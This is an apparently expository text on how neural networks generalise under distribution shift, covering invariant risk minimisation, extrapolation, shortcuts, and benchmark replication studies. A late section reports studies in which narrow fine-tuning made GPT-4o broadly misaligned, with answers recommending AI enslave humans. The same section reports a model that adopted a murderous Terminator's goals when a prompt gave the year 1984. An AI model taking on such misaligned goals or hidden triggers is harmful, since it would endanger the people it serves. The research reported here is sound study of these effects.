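Suppose half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia, and an X-ray has two features whose errors are independent. A shadow on the lung indicates the correct diagnosis for 80 percent of patients at every hospital. A grainy texture, which comes from portable scanners, indicates it for 95 percent at hospital A and 85 percent at hospital B, but only 20 percent at hospital C.

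Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from A and B produces a classifier that follows the texture whenever the features disagree, because the texture is right 90 percent of the time. At C this classifier is right for 20 percent of patients. IRM excludes the texture because a grainy X-ray means a 95 percent chance of pneumonia at A and an 85 percent chance at B, so no single prediction minimises the log loss at both. The shadow means an 80 percent chance at both. A classifier that uses only the shadow is right 80 percent of the time at C, but it is less accurate than the texture classifier by 15 percentage points at A and 5 at B.

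The constraint's effect depends on the choice of loss. Under zero-one loss, it would not exclude "grainy means pneumonia", because that rule is the best use of the texture at both A and B. Practical versions of IRM replace the constraint with a penalty that is large when rescaling the network's output would lower the loss in some environment.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that any algorithm with guarantees on new distributions must implicitly encode causal structure. His theorem assumes a fixed causal mechanism and treats a feature as spurious if its relationship to the label changes. But a shadow on an X-ray is an effect of pneumonia rather than a cause, so how strongly it predicts pneumonia depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, the chance that a patient with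 a shadow has it is $0.08/0.26$, or 31 percent, instead of 80 percent. The anatomical feature then fails IRM's test, although the disease affects the lung as before. Importance weighting gives a guarantee without identifying any causes, but only for one known shift rather than every possible change of environment.

IRM can fail even when an invariant relationship exists. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proved that, in a linear model, IRM generally needs more training environments than there are spurious features. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features can look invariant. In the X-ray example, a scanner artefact that happens to be right for 90 percent of patients at both A and B would pass the test.

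Their objection for nonlinear networks is more serious. They construct a predictor that uses the invariant features on almost all the training data but relies on spurious ones for inputs far from it. Its penalty in the training environments is close to zero, so IRM cannot easily distinguish it from the right solution. If a new environment differs enough from the old ones, the predictor relies on spurious features for most of its inputs. Litman and Guo's altered network was built similarly, with a change that no training example would reveal. Adding environments helps only if they cover those distant inputs, or if something about the network or its training rules out such a predictor.

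### What replaces identical distributions

| Approach | Assumption | Data needed from the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | $p(y\mid x)$ is fixed, the old support covers the new one, and the weights are moderate | Unlabelled X-rays |
| Label-shift correction | $p(x\mid y)$ is fixed | Unlabelled X-rays |
| Worst-group limit | The new population is a mixture of known groups | None |
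| Ben-David bound | Some available classifier does well at both hospitals, and $D$ is small | Unlabelled X-rays |
| Smoothness bound | The labelling rule is fixed, and the loss varies slowly compared with the distance between the populations | Unlabelled X-rays |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Some relationship holds at every hospital, and the training hospitals differ enough to expose the others | None, but labelled data from several other hospitals |

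Unlabelled X-rays can show that the inputs have changed, but checking whether the labels still relate to them as before requires some diagnoses from the second hospital. If doctors there diagnose 1,000 randomly chosen patients, the hold-out bound gives the classifier's error rate there to within 4.3 percentage points, without any assumption about the first hospital. The second hospital can also use other new diagnoses for training. Ben-David and colleagues analyse learners that minimise a weighted average of the errors on old and new data, and show how the best weighting depends on the two sample sizes and the distance between the distributions.

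## What a network does on inputs unlike its training data

A trained network returns an output for any input of the right size, even one unlike any of its training examples. People usually call this extrapolation, but the word has at least three meanings.

In the geometric sense, a network extrapolates on any input outside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Other researchers use "extrapolation" for inputs outside the support of the training distribution, meaning inputs that could never occur in training, however large the sample. Still others use it for inputs far from every training example.

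These meanings can conflict. Suppose the training inputs are uniformly distributed over two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. The input 1.5 is inside the hull but outside the support. An input just below the smallest training example is outside the hull, but it is very close to an example and can be within the support. In the 100-dimensional cube discussed earlier, a new draw is always within the support but is typically far from every one of a million training examples.

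In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict inside gaps in their training data. They used a search procedure to find connected, hard-to-predict regions in the interior of 40 tabular datasets, then trained models without those regions and tested on them. A model that adds up smooth functions of one or two features lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. Smoothness may have helped the model predict inside the gaps, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

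### Why nearly every test point lies outside the hull

Networks almost always extrapolate under the geometric definition, even on i.i.d. test data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues this for data with more than about 100 dimensions. In one dimension, a new draw falls outside the range of $n$ earlier ones with probability $2/(n+1)$, or about two in a million for a million examples. In high dimensions, it almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the training data because most of the volume lies near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes.

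In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, for example, half of all points are more than 0.993 from the centre. A weighted average of training points can equal such a point $x$ only if at least one training point falls in the slice of the ball that starts at $x$ and extends outward in the direction of $x$. This slice contains less than $10^{-92}$ of the ball's volume, so a million training points will almost certainly miss it.

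Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi that the chance of a new input landing in the convex hull of the training examples goes to zero as the dimension $d$ grows if there are fewer than $2^{d/2}/d$ examples. For $d=100$ this is about 11 trillion. They also state that the chance goes to one above this threshold, but the slice calculation shows that the hull needs far more examples to contain a typical point in a ball.

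Even when data have a low intrinsic dimension, new inputs can fall outside the convex hull of the training examples. In one of Balestriero and colleagues' experiments, the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions. The number of examples needed for new points to fall within the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. The researchers also tested the representations inside networks. Using 30 of the 512 coordinates that a trained image network computes, they found that the hull of the training images contained 14 percent of test images for handwritten digits, 1 percent for ImageNet and about zero for CIFAR-10. Using more coordinates could not raise these figures.

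If nearly all test points are outside the convex hull of the training data, being outside it can't explain why a network gets some of them wrong. In an extreme case, ten-bit strings, the inputs are the corners of a cube. No corner is a weighted average of the others, so every unlabelled string is outside the hull, even if it differs from a labelled one in a single bit. The same is true of the pairs of numbers given to the transformer that learned modular addition. If each number is represented as a point on a circle, every pair lies on a sphere, so all the unseen pairs are outside the hull of the training pairs, yet the network answered them correctly.

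Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the hull also depends on the coordinates. Points on an arc between two training points are outside the hull in the plane but inside it if you describe them by their angle. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then used a second network to compress the 128 values in their last hidden layer to four or eight numbers. The compression preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and nearly all test images were inside the hull in these coordinates.

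With 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare the two criteria. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the network classified an image correctly much better than hull membership did. The network usually classified images outside the hull correctly if they were close to a training example, and it was more often wrong on distant images inside the hull. This supports the distance criterion for ordinary test images, although the network itself learned the space in which he measured distance. The results don't show how networks behave much further from the training data.

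### Straight lines far from the data

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$. Along a ray $x=tv$ from the origin, $w\cdot x+b$ equals $t(w\cdot v)+b$, and its sign stops changing once $t$ exceeds $|b|/|w\cdot v|$. From then on, the unit is either off or a linear function of $t$. The same argument applies to each later layer, so a plain ReLU network eventually becomes linear along every ray from the origin.

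In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that their networks' predictions usually become close to linear almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there explained over 99 percent of the variation. They also proved that, for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, the slope is within $\varepsilon$ of its final value at a distance of order $1/\varepsilon$.

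Suppose such a network learns $x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1. Its slope at $x=1$ is about 2, so if it continues in a straight line, it predicts about 19 at $x=10$, where the correct value is 100. Xu and colleagues' networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots.

Linear extrapolation is harmless if the target is linear and the training data cover every direction. The functions $x$ and $\max(0,x)$ agree on all positive numbers, so positive examples alone don't determine what a ReLU network will do on negative inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that very wide networks converge to a linear target everywhere if the support of the training data includes points in all directions. When they restricted some coordinates of the training data to positive values, the errors outside the training range were much larger.

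Some nonlinear problems become linear if the architecture handles the nonlinear part. For example, an algorithm can find shortest paths in a road network by repeatedly updating each town's distance from the starting point. It adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road, then takes the minimum of these sums. If the architecture takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition. Networks built this way can work on larger maps and longer roads than those in training, but the designer has to know which nonlinear operation the problem needs.

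For classifiers, linear growth leads to overconfidence. Along a ray, the difference between two class scores eventually grows in proportion to distance. If it grows by 0.5 per unit, moving 20 units further adds 10 to the difference, and two classes that were equally likely now have probabilities of 99.995 and 0.005 percent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in almost every direction the confidence in some class approaches 100 percent, unless two classes have exactly the same slope. Dividing all the scores by a constant makes this happen farther from the data but doesn't prevent it.

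The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues still found that networks made highly confident predictions on unrelated images and noise. They reduced this confidence by training networks to give every class equal probability on noise images.

### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite behaviour. As high-dimensional inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a single value. This value was usually close to the optimal constant solution, the best output for a network that has to ignore its input:

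$$c^*=\arg\min_c\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(c,y_i).$$

For squared loss, $c^*$ is the average training label. For cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training set.

The researchers measured how different two datasets were by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. Across eight datasets, including sketches of familiar objects and skin images from other countries, predictions were generally closer to the constant when the classifier could more easily distinguish the inputs from the training data. The result for product reviews is less convincing because the researchers kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about such inputs anyway.

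They explain the drift as follows:

1. Training leaves each weight matrix sensitive mainly to a few directions, which contain most of the signal from the training inputs.
2. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly in other directions, so it shrinks as it passes through the layers.
3. In the later layers, the constants that the network adds at each step outweigh what remains of the signal.
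4. The output that these constants produce on their own is close to the optimal constant solution.

Measurements on several image networks agreed with each step, but the theory behind step 4 is weaker. In a simplified network, the final constant depends on the labels of the examples with the smallest margins, so it reflects the whole training set only if those labels are typical.

The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits produced larger internal signals and moved predictions away from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions moved towards the constant if the photographs were blurred but away from it if they contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier photographs, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

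As inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs can drift towards a constant, and whether this is harmless depends on what the constant makes the system do. In one test, a system earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any one class is $0.1\cdot1-0.9\cdot4=-3.5$. A network that predicts rewards therefore drifts towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains more often as the inputs become less familiar. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never abstained, because its training labels did not include that option. Drift is also a problem when classes are unbalanced. If 99 percent of the X-rays in a training set are healthy, a classifier that drifts to the constant will label an unfamiliar X-ray healthy with 99 percent confidence.

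Linear growth and drift are compatible because they describe different kinds of change. Hein and colleagues move an input ever further in one direction. Kang and colleagues use images that vary in direction but stay limited in size, and their theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1. A network's confidence can therefore rise as an input gets larger and fall as its direction becomes less like those in the training data.

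### Green, grue and the top-left pixel

These tendencies don't determine which of two rules a network has learned if both fit the training data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "emeralds are green".

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions an arbitrary date, since whether a word's definition needs a date depends on one's vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards", which also mentions the date.

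*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a modern example. A network learns to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The rules "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" both fit these photographs, because the second rule gives the right answer whenever the pixel is red. It gives the wrong answer when the pixel is yellow, so the two rules disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Collecting more photographs with a red pixel does not help, because both rules fit those too.

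### The sparsity theorem

Aaronson and colleagues propose preferring rules that depend on few features. A function is $k$-sparse if it uses at most $k$ of the $n$ available features. If one feature represents the animal and another represents the pixel, the "cat" rule is 1-sparse and the XOR rule is 2-sparse.

Suppose the target $f$ is $k$-sparse, and let $d$ be the VC dimension of the functions that the learner can build from any $k$ chosen features. Their theorem requires a number of i.i.d. examples of order

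$$\frac{d+k\log n}{\varepsilon},$$

multiplied by a further logarithmic factor that depends on $\varepsilon$ and the allowed failure probability. With high probability, every $k$-sparse function $h$ that fits all the examples then has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the training distribution. It has the same guarantee on any other distribution in which the features used by $f$ or $h$ have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change arbitrarily.

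The proof is short:

1. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose the features. Searching over them adds a term of order $k\log n$ to the VC dimension.
2. The standard bound for i.i.d. data then limits the error of every fitting function on the training distribution.
3. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in both places, the error rate is the same too.

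The expression above grows slowly with the number of irrelevant features. With $d=10$, $k=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is about 4,500 for a thousand features and 7,900 for a million. The Ben-David bound, by contrast, can be useless in the pixel example, as it was for X-rays with the hospital's name printed in a corner.

The training and test distributions have to match on the features of $h$ as well as those of $f$. If the learner picks the XOR rule, the guarantee covers only photographs in which the pixel is still red. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude the XOR rule when $k$ is 2 or more. Choosing the rule with the fewest features excludes it in this example, but that preference is an assumption about the learner. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version in which the distributions over the relevant features only have to overlap. If every sufficiently likely event at test time was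 at least $r$ times as likely in training, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about $1/r$.

### Whether the world comes in features

The example assumes that "cat" is one feature, but an image classifier receives pixels, and recognising a cat may take thousands of them. The XOR rule uses at most one more pixel than "cat" does, which is a weak reason to reject it. Goodman's reply also applies. If the features are the pixel colour and "cat XOR pixel colour", the XOR rule is 1-sparse and "cat" is 2-sparse.

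Aaronson and colleagues argue that experience arrives in distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels, but they acknowledge that the coordinates of a dataset can be arbitrary and that the first layer of a network often mixes them. They address this with a second theorem about functions of the form $f(x)=g(Wx)$, where $W$ reduces the $n$ coordinates to $k$ weighted sums. This theorem's guarantee requires the two distributions to match on the subspace spanned by the weighted sums in $f$ and $h$.

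Rotating the coordinates does not affect this property, so the theorem no longer depends on which axes we choose. But for natural classes of functions, the number of examples needed now grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $\log n$. The theorem also does not fully answer Goodman's objection, because replacing "cat" by "cat XOR pixel colour" is not a linear change of coordinates. We still have to choose a representation in advance, as we did for smoothness.

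An ordinary network may not meet the theorem's condition either. If an input is zero in every training example, gradient descent leaves its first-layer weights at their random initial values, unless something like weight decay removes them. The network's output can therefore still depend on that input. For a single pixel the effect is usually small, because the output of a reasonably smooth network does not flip when one pixel changes. A bias toward smooth functions therefore also favours "cat" over the XOR rule.

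Aaronson and colleagues tested sparsity on US census data. They trained linear classifiers on 80 percent of a sample of 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. They then tested the classifiers on the other 20 percent and on 58,797 Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 input columns each classifier used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
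|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The accuracies give equal weight to high and low earners. Beyond about 100 columns, accuracy hardly changed in California but eventually fell by more than nine points in Texas, so test data from California could not have revealed the drop. The researchers describe this as an association rather than a test of their theorem, because they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which ones the true relation uses. The encoding may also explain part of the drop, because categories found only in California became columns that are always zero for Texans.

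### Shortcuts

Researchers had observed networks learning the wrong rule long before this theorem. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) called such a rule a shortcut if it works on ordinary test data but fails under other conditions. In their simplest example, a small network learned to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere, it classified them by position.

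Geirhos and others had found a similar problem in image classifiers in 2019. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96 percent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, the figure was 22 percent. Shape and texture usually agree in ordinary photographs, so test accuracy doesn't show which one a network relies on.

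Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will choose a shortcut. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe, plus an average of $D(p)$ extra bits for each of $N$ labels because its predictions are imperfect. The total is

$$L(p)+N\,D(p).$$

Suppose a rule that recognises a bird by its shape takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule that looks for water in the background, but saves 0.1 bits in encoding each label. The shape rule then gives a shorter total description of the rule and labels only when there are more than 100,000 examples.

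More data can also worsen predictions on inputs unlike the training data. If photographs contain complicated marks that reveal where they were taken, and the location helps to predict the label, a learner with enough data will gain from memorising the marks. Its predictions may then fail in a new location. Marty and colleagues tested both cases by adding colours and watermarks to handwritten digits, and report that networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. The theory assumes, as an idealisation, that training finds the shortest description.

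### Equally good models that differ elsewhere

Even the random starting weights can affect which rule a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on i.i.d. test data but behave differently in use. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about 76 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was more than 2 points. A developer who picked a copy by its ordinary test score would therefore leave its accuracy on pixelated images almost to chance.

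The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to obtain more reward. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward.

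When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, so its skills had carried over to the new levels, but its behaviour no longer served the intended purpose. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, because in those levels going to the coin and running to the end were rewarded differently. This fix requires someone to notice the ambiguity before training ends.

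### What language models learn from narrow fine-tuning

The networks in these experiments are small or old, but large language models can also generalise in unintended ways. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 programming requests, with answers that had undisclosed security flaws. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

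The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act maliciously". A control experiment suggests that the context of the requests affected which rule the model learned. Fine-tuning on similar code did not produce the broad effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice become broadly misaligned instead of giving bad advice only about medicine. To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes to its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again. The broad solution also achieved a lower loss for the same size of weight change, and random changes to the weights damaged it less. So the narrower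 rule was harder for the network to represent, presumably because earlier training had already given it a general representation of harmful behaviour.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also cause broad generalisation. In another 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use bird names from a 19th-century book. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. They also trained a model to behave like the benevolent Terminator of the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator instead. The training data contained no examples of this behaviour and no mention of 1984, so a test set drawn from the same data would not have detected it.

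## Measured accuracy under distribution shift

Collecting a benchmark's test set a second time produces one of the mildest distribution shifts researchers have studied. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* The classifiers they tested are now old, but later work on distribution shift builds on their findings.

### Collecting the same test set twice

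For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the team labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals, paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object, and kept 10,000 of them.

Every model did worse on the new pictures:

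| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
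| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

The drops are too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error with 10,000 pictures is about one point. The latest models lost the least accuracy, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Developers had tuned their models on the old test sets for years, but if this had inflated the original scores, the latest models should have lost the most, because they had benefited most from the tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder, though they could not rule out that the original scores of all the models were inflated equally.

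The probit scale in the last column replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 97.7 percent becomes about 2. On this scale, the models in the table lost nearly the same amount on each benchmark, even though their drops on CIFAR-10 range from 3 to 12.5 percentage points.

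Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a pattern. Suppose each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a classifier of skill $s$ gets it right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Its accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the new pictures are harder on average but their difficulty varies as much as before, $\mu$ rises and every classifier's accuracy drops by the same amount on the probit scale.

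Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers selected pictures. They recorded the share of workers who accepted each Flickr picture as an example of its class. In the new ImageNet test set described above, this share averaged 73 percent, close to the 71 percent for the original pictures, and accuracy across all models averaged 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original test set. When the researchers instead chose the pictures that workers accepted most often, the share averaged 93 percent and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. All the pictures in both new versions had correct labels.

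Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that the matching had made the new test set harder. Each share came from only a handful of workers, so it was noisy. Flickr search results contain more unclear pictures than a cleaned dataset does, so a Flickr picture with a measured share of 70 percent is more likely than a dataset picture with the same share to be an unclear one that happened to get generous workers. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The networks are still sensitive to harder pictures, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they fail on new pictures that are equally clear.

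### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) later extended the comparison to larger shifts in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks, nearest-neighbour predictors and logistic regression. They tested each on data from the training distribution and on data from a different one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale.

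When each model's accuracy on the new data was plotted against its accuracy on the original data, the points lay close to a straight line for many pairs of datasets. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line explains, was 0.997 for a second replication of the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The line was usually below the diagonal, so models lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount. Training on less data, stopping early or changing the size of the network moved a model along the line.

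The Ben-David bound does not imply this, because it only limits how far apart the two error rates can be. Miller and colleagues give a simple case in which a line appears. Labels are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs with label $y$ are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ has length 1.

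1. The classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, so its probit value is $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma$.
2. Let the shift change the mean $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. The new probit value is
$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta .$$
3. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$. For large $d$ the last term almost vanishes, and all classifiers lie close to a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

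With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 95 percent accuracy before the shift has 87.5 percent accuracy after it, and one that starts at 99 percent falls to 94.8 percent.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An adversary who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to reduce accuracy as much as possible. A network already trained on data containing the shift may instead lie above the line.

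The theory also requires the shift to leave the shape of the input distribution unchanged apart from its scale. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was independent in every pixel, $R^2$ was 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

A straight line fits poorly even for some of the shifts that the researchers list as linear. One of their tasks is to recognise animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with test photographs taken by cameras at new locations. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.881 for networks first trained on ImageNet, but only 0.536 for those trained only on the wildlife photographs.

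### Tumours at a new hospital

The wildlife and satellite tasks come from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. *WILDS* includes only datasets on which models trained in the ordinary way lost a lot of accuracy. It leaves out others with real shifts but no large loss, so it shows that large losses happen but not how common they are.

Camelyon17, another of its datasets, resembles the hospital example used earlier. Each input is a small patch of a microscope image of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the label records whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Most of the shift comes from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue.

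Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy on image patches from the training hospitals and accuracy on patches from the new hospital. Among models with 95 percent accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Strong data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced it considerably.

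Miller and colleagues suspect that accuracy on Camelyon17's shifted data varies partly because patches from the same slide are similar, which reduces the effective sample size. When they imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building test sets from altered copies of a few images, accuracies on the shifted data became much more variable. Repeating the training images had a smaller effect. These results do not prove that similarity between patches causes the variation in Camelyon17.

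In self-learning, a trained network labels new, unlabelled inputs and then trains on those labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that this improved accuracy on Camelyon17, where all the test patches come from one new hospital whose images have their own consistent appearance. It did not improve accuracy on the satellite images or on another WILDS dataset. Both have test sets that mix many kinds of shift.

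### When higher accuracy predicts lower accuracy

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where the relation reverses and the models that did better on the training distribution did worse on the new one. In the earlier X-ray example, a classifier that relies on the grainy texture rather than the shadow on the lung does better at the two training hospitals and worse at the third.

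Training here favors the model that will do worse, unlike in the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Choosing between models by ordinary test accuracy, the recommended method in many benchmarks, then selects the model that does worse after the shift.

### Specialised methods and ordinary training

Researchers have proposed many training methods to improve accuracy on new distributions, including group DRO and invariant risk minimisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that published comparisons of these methods often used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. They built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated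 this for every domain.

The DomainBed study compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on all the training domains together, with eight specialised methods. It gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings and trained 45,900 networks in total. When carefully implemented, ordinary training matched the best available results on all the datasets and beat the best published figures on several, for instance with 67.5 percent accuracy against 65.5 on pictures of office and household objects. Part of that lead may come from using a larger network than most earlier work, but this cannot explain why the specialised methods did no better within DomainBed.

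Choosing a method's settings is particularly difficult. In one DomainBed dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in two domains, and the relationship reverses in a third. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracy on the reversed domain: 21.1 percent for ordinary training, 21.5 for invariant risk minimisation and between 20.3 and 27.6 for twelve other methods. Guessing would score 50. The paper's own method reached 59.9. A developer who chooses settings using held-out examples from the first two domains will favour a network that uses colour, even if the training method can also produce one that does not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

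Two papers also offer explanations for why the specialised methods gained so little. Most of these methods add a penalty to the training loss, for example for features that differ between domains. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that the penalty makes the network fit the training data worse, which cancels the benefit. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, think results mostly depend on the balance between fitting the data and keeping the predictor simple. They recommend ordinary training with regularisation, tuned by leaving out one training domain at a time.

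DomainBed's conclusion no longer holds in its original form. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on five of the datasets, starting from an open version of CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP turns pictures and texts into vectors and learns to place each picture near its caption. It can then classify a picture without further training by finding the closest of several texts, such as "a photo of a dog".

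| Training on the known domains | Average accuracy | Well-aligned pictures | Poorly aligned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP as it is) | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL (makes features match across domains) | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MPA (averages weights during training) | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood (stays close to CLIP's weights and outputs) | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
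| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

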